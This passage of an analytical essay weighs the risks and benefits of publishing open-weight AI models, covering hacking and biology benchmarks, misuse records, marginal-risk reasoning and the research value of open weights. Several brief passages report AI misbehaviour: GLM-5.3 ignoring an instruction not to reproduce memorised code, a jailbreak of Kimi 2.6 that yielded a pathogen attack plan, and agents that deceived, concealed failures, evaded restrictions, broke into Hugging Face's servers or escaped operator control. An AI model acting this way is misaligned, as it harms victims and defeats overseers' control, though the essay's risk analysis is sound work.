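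This is consistent with CAISI's verdict, though it sounds more alarming. Mythos Preview dates from April and GLM-5.3 from August, so if they are roughly equal, the lag is about four months. Mythos Preview was no longer Anthropic's best model when Anthropic made the comparison. Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with the newer Mythos 5, which Anthropic also restricts to vetted organisations, and found a clear gap. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* gives Z.ai's ExploitBench scores as 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5.

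GLM-5.3 has therefore scored both 12% and 54% on the same benchmark. Most of the difference probably comes from how the testers count. Anthropic's figure counts only complete attacks. Z.ai gives partial credit for milestones, as CAISI does, and its page for *GLM-5.3* explains that it pools them: if the model reached a milestone in any of three revisions of a task, the milestone counts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model makes three attempts at one flaw:

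| Attempt | Milestones reached, out of 16 | Complete attack? |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | No |
| Second | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 | No |
| Third | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | No |

The average attempt reached 35% of the milestones. Pooled together, the attempts reached eight different milestones, or 50%, but none completed an attack. A headline could accurately use any of these figures. The pooled score is more relevant to someone worried about a patient attacker, and the rate of complete attacks to someone worried about a finished weapon.

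Results also depend on which part of an attack the benchmark covers. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws and confirm that they are real, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5. The gap was wider in a timed test of turning flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247.

DeepSeek V4-Pro's measured lag behind the frontier depends on the choice of tests. It was five months behind on AISI's narrow tasks and more than seven on The Last Ones. CAISI put it eight months behind in overall ability, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

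A model may also do well on a test because it saw the material in training. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The remembered code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only supported a finding it had already made. In another test, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory too, so this doesn't necessarily favour open ones, but a high score can overstate how well a model would do with unfamiliar software. An attacker who targets popular open-source programs would benefit from the same memory.

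Private tests avoid some of this problem. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another programming language.

The treatment of safeguards also varies. When CAISI measured ability, it switched off the American models' outer filters but left all models' trained refusals in place. This is a sensible way to compare what the models can do, but the public can't use the American models without those filters, whereas anyone can run an open-weight model without filters.

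Commercial interests could bias the companies' results, but in this case both companies had a reason to present GLM-5.3 as formidable. Z.ai was launching the model, and Anthropic wants governments to test such models. The government institutes have less to gain from a particular score, although CAISI explicitly compares American models with Chinese ones. The institutes agree with Anthropic on the size of the lag, which makes that estimate more credible than any one company's benchmark would.

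Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. The model did not refuse any of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The gap is large even allowing for the different scenarios.

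### The newest releases

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 5, 2026. The company had tried to limit the model's hacking ability by removing related material from the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning environments. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking benchmark, while a similar version trained without these measures scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*.

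It still appears to be better at hacking than any open-weight model before it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 published Moonshot's comparison with other models in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Four of the rows, in percentages, are:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 75.5 | 66.9 | 74.2 | 74.1 |
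| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 74.7 | 54.4 | 91.0 | 100 |
| ExploitGym (building attacks) | 20.7 | 15.0 | 34.5 | 42.4 |
| BioMysteryBench (biology) | 80.6 | 79.6 | 81.9 | 78.9 |

Moonshot said that it aims not to publish weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability. On these figures it met that aim, because the closed models are well ahead. But a developer can meet it and still make more hacking ability available to download. K3.1 Pro scored 20 points more on ExploitBench than GLM-5.3. The benchmark will also soon stop being useful, because a closed model has already scored 100.

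There seem to be no public outside tests yet of the dangerous abilities of K3.1 Pro or of Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo scored 74.2 on the DeepSWE software engineering benchmark, just below the 77.9 that Amazon measured for K3.1 Pro. Mistral Large 4 scored 59.1. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that its weights came out at about the same time as K3.1 Pro's.

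These coding scores are a poor guide to danger, because models with similar scores can differ widely in their ability to build attacks. K3.1 Pro did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra at software engineering but far worse at building attacks. Ergo could likewise be much better or much worse at this than GLM-5.3. A reasonable guess is that Mistral Large 4 is the least dangerous of the three, but only a test could confirm it.

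### Biology

Open and closed models perform almost the same on general biology. Those in Moonshot's comparison all scored between 78.9 and 81.9 on BioMysteryBench, and GLM-5.3 did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra. Scores were also close on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2, 90.9% for Opus 4.8 and 92.9% for Mythos Preview.

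Either the open models have caught up in this field or the tests no longer separate strong models from very strong ones. The second explanation seems likely for GPQA Diamond, because every model scores near the top. In both cases, the four-month lag in hacking is not a reason to expect four months to prepare in biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its results.

These benchmarks test knowledge of ordinary science, not whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A weapon-maker would need much of this knowledge, but millions of harmless people also have it.

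CAISI asked GLM-5.2, an open model, a set of sensitive questions about dangerous biology. It answered a much larger share of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI graded compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a long, confident and wrong answer would have counted as a bad result for safety even though it might waste an attacker's time.

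Demonstrations by security companies have the same weakness. Mindgard, which helps organisations defend their AI systems, got Moonshot's older Kimi 2.6 to ignore its restrictions, and CBS News reports that the model then offered a detailed plan for an attack with AI-designed pathogens. This shows that the model's refusals were weak, but it is almost no evidence of whether the plan would have worked.

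#### Trials with people

Trials with human participants are more informative because they measure what people achieve with a model's help. In the March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, language models made novices about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions. That multiple alone isn't enough to judge how capable they became, because a fourfold rise could take novices from 5% to 20%, which would still leave them unreliable, or from 20% to 80%, which would make them reliable.

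In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. About 5% of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. The group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

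The results of the two trials can both be correct. Laboratory work depends on handling equipment, noticing that a culture looks wrong and repeating a step until it succeeds, and these skills are slow to learn from text. That would also fit gpt-oss's weakness at diagnosing failed experiments.

The laboratory result is only moderately reassuring, however. About four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. The models dated from mid-2025, and the participants were beginners. A trained microbiologist stuck on one step might gain much more from a model than a beginner stuck on all of them.

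Neither trial shows what the open-weight models of late 2026 would add with their refusals removed. A good test would give such a model to people with different amounts of training, let them work for months, and measure their success in the lab using a harmless substitute for the dangerous organism. It would be expensive, and several new models would probably come out before it ended. For now, the risk in biology is much more uncertain than the risk in hacking, and the possible harm is larger.

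### Recorded misuse

Open-weight models have clearly played a part in very few publicly known cases of serious harm. One possible case is an attack on Taiwan's government. The security company Dream found that the attackers had used open-source AI agents (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

That finding does not establish that releasing a model's weights caused harm. An agent consists of a model and the program that runs it, and either may be open. An open-source agent program can send its requests to a closed model as easily as to a downloaded one, so "open-source AI agents" could describe an attack that used no downloaded weights. Even if the weights were open, the attackers might have done as well with ordinary hacking tools. To count this as harm caused by a release, an investigator would need to identify the model, show what it did, and give some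 reason to think the attack would have failed or been smaller without it.

Models have also accidentally done harm that nobody asked for, but the best-known cases involve closed models. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models, according to The Straits Times. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control, as some agents at American companies had.

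The short record of known misuse is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because developers can't monitor how downloaded models are used and so can't report misuse as Anthropic did with Claude. Investigators who find malicious code on a victim's computer usually can't tell from the code whether a model wrote it, or which one.

Suppose, for illustration, that investigators had a 10% chance of tracing any given attack to the open-weight model used in it. The chance that ten such attacks would all go untraced is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so an empty record would be quite compatible with ten attacks. With 100 attacks, the chance falls to about 0.003%. The empty record therefore does count against the idea that open models are already behind a large number of attacks, unless the chance of tracing each one is much lower than 10%.

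The strongest open models are new. By early December 2026, GLM-5.3 had been available to download for about three months and K3.1 Pro for one. Most of the experience with open models comes from weaker ones such as gpt-oss and DeepSeek R1, and the absence of disasters from those is little evidence that the newer models are safe.

### Defensive use

The clearest documented security benefit of open weights comes from Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in at the company. Its staff needed to take apart the attackers' tools to see how they worked. They tried advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, but the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attempted attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports.

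Defenders often have to do the same things as attackers, such as finding a flaw, building an attack to prove that the flaw is real, and examining malicious code. A filter that sees only a few requests can't easily tell defenders from attackers. During a break-in, a defender may not have time to ask a model's developer for an exception to the filter. An open-weight model on the defender's own machines works immediately and keeps the evidence private.

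Hugging Face has a stake in open models, and a single case can't show how often defenders meet this problem. Closed models have also helped defenders a great deal when developers arranged the work in advance. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. They got a head start on attackers, but everyone outside the project had to wait.

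GLM-5.3 has helped defenders too. While testing it, Anthropic's researchers used it to find previously unknown flaws in a web browser, which they reported to the browser's maintainers. Z.ai planned to use the model to audit selected open-source projects. It also planned to reserve the model's most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, a restriction it can enforce only on its own service.

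## How should a release decision weigh the risk?

The same model can help attackers and the people defending against them, so a developer can't decide whether to publish one just by asking whether it is dangerous. A more useful question is how much danger publication would add. This is the release's marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

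Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all the possibilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people has a 2% chance of happening this year, and that publishing a certain model would raise the chance to 3%. Expected deaths rise from 20 to 30, so the marginal risk is 10 expected deaths. A government planning its defences should consider all 30, but the developer's choice affects only 10.

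Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a procedure. Some of them had already recommended it in a policy brief, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that studies often showed that an open model could do something harmful, but not that attackers lacked other ways to do it. For example, accurate information about dangerous pathogens is available from the internet as well as from a language model. Their procedure has six steps, in which analysts identify the attacker and the method, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, give evidence of what open models add, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state their assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of them.

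They also tried the procedure on two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that searches for security flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for decades and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because people could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone, and there were already victims.

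The verdict on security flaws is out of date, and the analysis needs redoing, because open models can now build working attacks. The verdict depended on there being no known case of attackers successfully using open models to exploit such flaws, and on defenders continuing to have better tools.

### Compared with what?

The size of the marginal risk depends on what people could use if the developer did not publish. Suppose that a criminal group is planning an attack, and that its chance of success depends on its tools as follows (the numbers are again invented):

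| Tools the group can use | Chance of success | What the new model would add |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 1% | 4 points |
| Web search and closed models | 2% | 3 points |
| All of these and existing open models | 4% | 1 point |
| All of these and the new open model | 5% | |

Four points, three points and one point are all accurate figures for what the new model adds. The decision to publish should use the one-point figure, because the group will have the other tools anyway.

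The comparison with web search is still useful for measuring what AI has added in total. Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call this a pre-AI baseline and contrast it with a post-AI baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available. They found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they meant. OpenAI's definition of High capability in biology refers to the tools of 2021, which is a pre-AI baseline.

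Publishing a model's weights adds less risk if attackers can easily trick an equally capable hosted model into helping them. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that closed models are safer. But a host can fix weak safeguards later, while attackers can keep using a model they have downloaded.

Existing open models are usually the most relevant comparison, and Thinking Machines judged Inkling against them. The company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use. This was sensible, because two models with the same test scores can differ in how many people can misuse them.

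However, the comparison changes with every release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticised it as "a moving target" and noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba had released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

A strict calculation would also count models that other developers are about to publish. If a competitor were certain to publish an equally capable model in four months, publishing now would add only four months of harm and four months of benefit. Developers should be wary of this argument because their competitors can use it too. If they all do, each publishes early because it expects the others to.

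#### Using a competitor as the baseline

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety policies referred to competitors' models when judging their own risk, some only by implication. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the other developer.

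This reasoning works for misuse only if attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold, since two models may have complementary strengths. The reasoning is weaker for accidents, because if one model gives bad medical advice, a second model that does the same will harm additional people.

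They also doubt that a company can measure a competitor's model and safeguards well enough to make the comparison. This objection is strong when the competitor's model is closed, but weaker when the weights are open, because anyone can download the model and run the same tests on it.

### A worked example

Marginal risk covers only the harm, and a developer also has to consider the benefits and the alternatives to publishing at once. The following example is purely illustrative. A model will be useful for two years. Publishing it yields benefits of 10 units a year, while hosting it yields 6. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it at any point leads to a harm of 400 units. Hosting it causes no harm. The developer has three choices:

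- Publish now: 2 × 10 − 0.05 × 400 = 0
- Host for both years: 2 × 6 = 12
- Host for a year, run a perfect test, and publish only if the model is safe: 6 + 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 = 15.8

With the last choice, the developer gets 6 units in the first year. In the second year, there is a 95% chance that the model passes the test and yields 10 units, and a 5% chance that it fails and the developer keeps hosting it, which yields 6.

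Waiting is worth 3.8 units more than hosting for both years because the developer can still publish once it knows more. Economists call this option value, and a developer that publishes at once gives it up. With these benefits, publishing at once is best only if the chance of danger is below about 1%.

Real tests are imperfect. If the test missed half of all dangerous models, waiting and then publishing would be worth 5.9 units, so the developer should host for both years instead. The test would have to catch at least 81% of dangerous models for the plan to be better than never publishing. If it caught none, the plan would be worth −4, which is worse than publishing immediately, because the developer would lose some of the first year's benefits and learn nothing.

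Delaying a release gives defenders time to repair software or improve their screening, so it can reduce the harm as well as reveal it. Thinking Machines therefore treats a decision to hold a model back as provisional.

But a delay can also have greater downsides than the example assumes. Open models now overtake one another within months, so few people might want a model that its developer had held back for a year. Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3 was much shorter and seems to have lasted weeks. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights last.

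#### When similar models are already public

Suppose next that people can already download similar models. Most attackers now have an alternative, so the release adds 90% less harm than before. But ordinary users have an alternative too, so the model may also add 90% less benefit, whether the developer hosts or publishes it. The value of each choice becomes:

| Choice | No similar models | 90% less added harm | 90% less added harm and benefit |
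|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Host for both years | 12 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Host, test, then publish if safe | 15.8 | 15.8 | 1.58 |

If only the harm shrinks, publishing now is the best choice, worth 18 units compared with 15.8 for waiting. If the benefit shrinks as well, waiting is again better, worth 1.58 units compared with 0 for publishing now. A developer that says its model adds little risk because similar models exist, but still claims the full benefits of openness, is measuring risk and benefit against different baselines.

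The reductions need not be equal, so the developer should argue for each one separately. For example, a model unusually good at a neglected language might add a lot for the people who speak it and almost nothing for hackers. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is not a complete way to make release decisions, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or consider what is lost by not publishing.

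### Small increases add up

Suppose every new open model raises expected harm by 5% over the level after the previous release, and every developer considers a 5% increase too small to prevent release. After ten releases, expected harm will have risen by about 63%, since 1.05^10 is about 1.63. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this kind of accumulation, and Williams and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep".

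The researcher David Krueger makes a harsher version of the argument in *Marginal risk is BS*. He argues that a developer can get round any limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps. If a 20% increase is too much for one release, four releases that each add 5% will together add slightly more than 20%. The number of developers matters too, because ten companies that each add 1% a month together add about 10% a month.

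Krueger also objects on moral grounds. He imagines a badly run laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and says that a second laboratory just as bad would not excuse the first. He is right, but judging the first by its marginal risk would not excuse it either. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one laboratory starts a pandemic in a given month is 1.99%, so each adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as it would alone.

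The standard leads to a more troubling result when harms overlap. Suppose two companies publish equally dangerous models in the same week, and attackers need only one. Each company can correctly say that its release made no difference given the other's, although the two releases together caused all the harm. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could claim that its own dust made no difference, but courts in some countries would hold all of them liable.

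The accumulation argument has some good replies. Defences may improve between releases, and if they reduce expected harm by 5% each time, the total stays roughly level. One developer holding back also achieves little if nine others keep publishing. Accumulation is therefore largely a coordination problem, which no method of assessing single releases could solve.

Even so, someone has to check whether defences are falling behind, and comparisons with the latest model won't show it. Chen and Alaga want developers to state which baseline they use and to prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Tse and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release. Measuring each model against a baseline from a fixed date, as well as against its competitors, would be an easy way to start. Krueger mentions a possible limit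 on how fast marginal risk may rise, but says he has not seen anyone propose one.

### Rare disasters dominate the sum

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (June 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered models that could give amateurs significant help in making biological weapons. He estimated that publishing such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had this ability.

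In most years, the actual number of deaths would probably be far lower, because nearly all of the estimate comes from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which by his figure killed around 30 million people. He put that added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. At exactly 0.1%, the expected toll would be 30,000 deaths a year. An expected toll of 100,000 requires a chance of about 0.33%, or less if some of the pandemics are deadlier than COVID-19.

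Experience can't show which figure is right, because even at 0.33% a year the average wait for such a pandemic would be about 300 years. One commenter thought 0.1% was too low. Another pointed out that terrorists already have cheap ways to kill many people and seldom use them, which suggests that few of them are trying to do as much damage as possible.

Greenblatt valued the expected deaths at between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, and doubted that the ordinary benefits of openness were that large. He still guessed that publication would do more good than harm, because open weights help outside researchers study how to keep AI under control. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected about 20% of people, or 1.6 billion, to die from a takeover or other causes linked to AI. A release would only have to reduce those expected deaths by one part in 16,000, or about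 100,000 deaths, to make up for a year of the pandemic risk.

Greenblatt's conclusion thus depends on an effect that is even harder to measure than the pandemic risk. A commenter said that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's V3 and R1, then the largest open models, and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, publishing small models would provide most of the research benefit with much less of the danger. Greenblatt agreed that the matter was very uncertain, and did not recommend campaigning for or against such releases. He expected open weights to become harmful overall once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or survive and copy themselves without human help.

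One response to this uncertainty is to leave out harms for which there is little evidence. Kapoor and colleagues exclude takeover scenarios as speculative, and say their procedure does not account for risks nobody has thought of yet. That keeps the analysis manageable, but someone who bases a decision on it is treating those harms as if their probability were zero.

Comparing a model's risk with that of public models is often better than estimating its total risk. A developer does not need to know the yearly chance of a pandemic to see that a model weaker at biology than several public ones probably adds little to that chance. Williams and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of comparisons with competitors, agree that relative risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk. If a model is clearly more dangerous than anything public, its developer has to estimate the probability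 of a disaster directly, and should check whether the decision would change if the estimate were ten times higher or lower.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Suppose that ten developers have similar models that none of them should publish. Each studies its model independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is:

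1 − (1 − 0.10)^10 = 65%

If one of ten developers misjudges the risk and releases a model's weights, the other nine can't undo the release, even if they all judged correctly. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this as a general problem whenever any member of a group can act for all of them. Even if everyone wants what is best for the world, and people overestimate the value of acting no more often than they underestimate it, the person with the highest estimate will be the one who acts.

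The introduction of wild rabbits to Australia is one example. Many people could have done it, and in 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, expecting them to do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. The developers could share their evidence, which may remove the disagreement. If that fails, each could allow for the chance that it is the most optimistic of the group, as a sensible bidder at an auction allows for the chance that the highest bid is too high. In the paper's model, both the true value of acting and the error in each person's estimate vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. If two people are deciding, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54. If four are deciding, the threshold rises to 1.

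The developers could also follow the group's decision even when they disagree with it. If the ten required a majority vote to publish, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 65% to about 0.015%. In a precedent from biology, a large group of American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They resumed after scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

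These figures apply only if the developers make their mistakes independently. In practice they use similar tests and read the same research, so they may all make the same mistake. If their errors were identical, the chance of a wrong release would be 10% with or without a vote. The real figure is probably between 10% and 65%, although commercial pressure to publish could raise it.

It is also unclear who should get a vote. A vote among developers would leave out everyone else the release might harm. It could also favour release, because organisations that thought such models too dangerous may never have built one.

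The main objection, which Bostrom and colleagues concede has force, is that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who acted against the views of their contemporaries. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with the same access would presumably have opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its case for unilateral action on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues respond to the objection that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that strong pressure to conform may have held people back too much in the past, so that the curse partly corrected for it. Developers of open models do not seem to face such pressure today, since publishing a strong model brings them attention and customers.

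The curse can also work in reverse. If ten reviewers could each veto a safe release, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, they would block it 65% of the time. Giving many bodies a veto is therefore not a good solution.

The unilateralist's curse is worse when developers judge their models by marginal risk. If the most optimistic of ten developers wrongly decides that its model is safe enough to publish, the other nine can then correctly find that their own releases would add little risk, and use that to justify releasing their models too.

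### Proposed rules for release

Several organisations have proposed rules so that developers don't have to estimate every quantity for each new model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that openness increase with demonstrated safety. Anyone could still download most models. If a leading model exceeded a danger threshold but was still valuable to science, only researchers with checked credentials could download its weights, much as medical databases restrict access to patient records. The paper acknowledges that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

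Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers may publish green-zone models, should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and should suspend the release of red-zone models. A model belongs in the green zone only if its risk would remain broadly acceptable after someone had maliciously fine-tuned it. They set the danger thresholds lower for open weights than for hosted models, because publication gives every kind of attacker access at once. But developers must place a model by making an overall judgement about its abilities, its likely misusers, the settings it will run in and society's defences, so two developers could easily disagree about the same model.

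Rules that put the burden of proof on the developer are well suited to irreversible decisions. But it is very hard to show that a model is safe, so applying these rules strictly could keep useful models private indefinitely.

A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's High rating, is simpler. Because the threshold is fixed, developers can't use a series of small increases in risk to justify releasing ever more dangerous models. But it ignores benefits, and it treats two nearly identical models very differently if they fall on opposite sides of it.

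As Williams and colleagues describe it, Meta's 2025 framework uses a relative threshold, under which a model counts as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, this is far too weak, because if two models could each enable the same attack, neither would be necessary for it and so neither would count as critical.

Thinking Machines proposes that at each step developers "choose the most open option the evidence supports". This uses option value well, because a developer can learn from each stage before widening access. But it is unclear whether the evidence supports publishing a model when nobody has shown that it is dangerous, or only once somebody has shown that it is safe. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not settled what evidence should justify each step or how uncertainty should affect the decision.

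The rules differ most over a model that could seriously help attackers but is no more dangerous than one already public:

| Rule | Likely decision |
|---|---|
| Openness in proportion to demonstrated safety | Withhold the weights, or give them only to vetted users |
| Fixed capability threshold | Withhold the weights |
| Meta's 2025 threshold | Publish |
| Most open option the evidence supports | Probably publish, if the comparison is convincing |

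Publishing this one model might well be right, since it would add little harm. The stricter rules give up whatever benefit publication would add so that one dangerous release does not automatically justify the next.

A developer could combine the two approaches by comparing the marginal harms and benefits of its options, while refusing to publish any model above a fixed level of danger, whatever its competitors have done. The developer would lose customers by keeping to this limit, and safety would improve little if others ignored it, so it would work best as a rule for the whole industry. Özcan and colleagues found no such common standard in 2025, when one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

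## What is gained by publishing weights, and who thinks it worth the risk?

EleutherAI made one of the first detailed cases that the benefits of publishing a language model's weights outweigh the risks. Stella Biderman, its executive director, later told a US Senate forum that independent researchers founded the group in 2020 because they expected models like GPT-3 to be the future of AI and thought OpenAI was stifling innovation by not releasing GPT-3. By 2021, EleutherAI's volunteers were building a model similar to GPT-3, which they planned to publish.

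### EleutherAI's case in 2021

EleutherAI accepted that releasing a model always involves a trade-off, but was "quite certain" that releasing its own would do more good than harm. Its main reason was safety research. Some of that research requires a model's weights, and some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe, so researchers had a chance to study models of its size before more dangerous ones arrived.

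EleutherAI claimed that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 simply by publishing the paper about it. The paper showed that a known design improved greatly at a larger scale, and anyone with enough money could then copy it. EleutherAI reasoned that if volunteers with donated chips could build such a model, just about anyone could.

Ben Cottier studied nine models for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* and concluded that publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up imitation more than any other factor he identified. Google and DeepMind already had the staff, data and chips, and mainly lacked the knowledge that such models were so useful. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 within seven months. Cottier estimated that without the published papers, another developer would have needed about six months to make the same discovery (90% interval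 1 to 18 months).

Later events gave little support to the other half of the claim. It took 23 months for any developer to share the weights of a model as good as GPT-3, and that developer, Meta, gave them only to researchers it approved. EleutherAI itself never matched GPT-3, since its GPT-NeoX-20B had about a ninth as many weights. Cottier was 85% confident that in the first two years only companies with more than $10 million in capital, sometimes working with universities or governments, had built models of this kind. But he thought hundreds or thousands of people could run one once they had the weights. In 2022, generating 150 million words cost about $240 in computing with a downloaded model and about $4,000 through OpenAI's API.

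Rich companies learned from the paper how to build such models, and much smaller groups could use them later, once weights were published. The 99% figure could be right only if nearly all the danger came from organisations able to build their own model. EleutherAI may have believed this, because it expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the damage. But the most dangerous actors aren't necessarily the richest, and much of the worry about open models today concerns small groups.

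EleutherAI's remaining argument, which mainly concerned propaganda, was that withholding models is "security through obscurity", or protecting a system by hiding how it works. It called language models a kind of Photoshop for text, and pointed out that banning Photoshop had not been the answer to faked photographs. It thought a company that put its model behind a paid API could claim credit for safety while cheap troll farms carried on as before.

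This comparison fits propaganda better than hacking or biology. Engineers distrust obscurity because a hidden design stops protecting anything once an attacker works it out. But a host also protects its model by monitoring requests, refusing some of them and closing accounts, and these measures work even if everyone knows the model's design. Still, EleutherAI was right that secrecy would only help temporarily.

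EleutherAI also said it would not release a model with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what such a system might do. That is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3 and 357 times the size of Kimi K3, so every open-weight model of 2026 is far below the limit. But the number of weights has turned out to be a poor guide to ability, since GLM-5.3 matched the much larger Kimi K3 on a general index. EleutherAI's reason for the limit still applies to any model whose abilities nobody has tested properly, whatever its size.

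### Research that needs the weights

The claim about safety research has held up best. To find out how a network does something, researchers often change part of it and see what happens. *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of findings from papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, recorded almost no evidence from such experiments for closed models and much more for open-weight ones.

Published weights also let outsiders repeat an experiment on the same model years later and check a developer's claims about the model's safety. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that developers of closed models disclose too little for reliable comparisons, so researchers generally shouldn't choose a closed model over an open-weight one just because its reported scores are higher.

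Many researchers now use open-weight models. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles and found 157,446 that had used language models in their research since 2023. Papers that use one family of models mostly apply it to some task, while papers that use several mostly compare them. In the first half of 2026, the shares using each family were:

| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
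|---|---|---|
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (Meta) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | 0.1% | 4.8% |

Researchers may choose open-weight models for reasons other than openness. In papers that used a single model family, and after adjusting for other differences, researchers at Chinese institutions used Chinese open-weight models 37.1% of the time, compared with 9.2% for papers with no visible link to China. For other open-weight models, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%. Dunivin concludes that scientists have not generally turned towards openness, and that price, language and availability also shape their choice.

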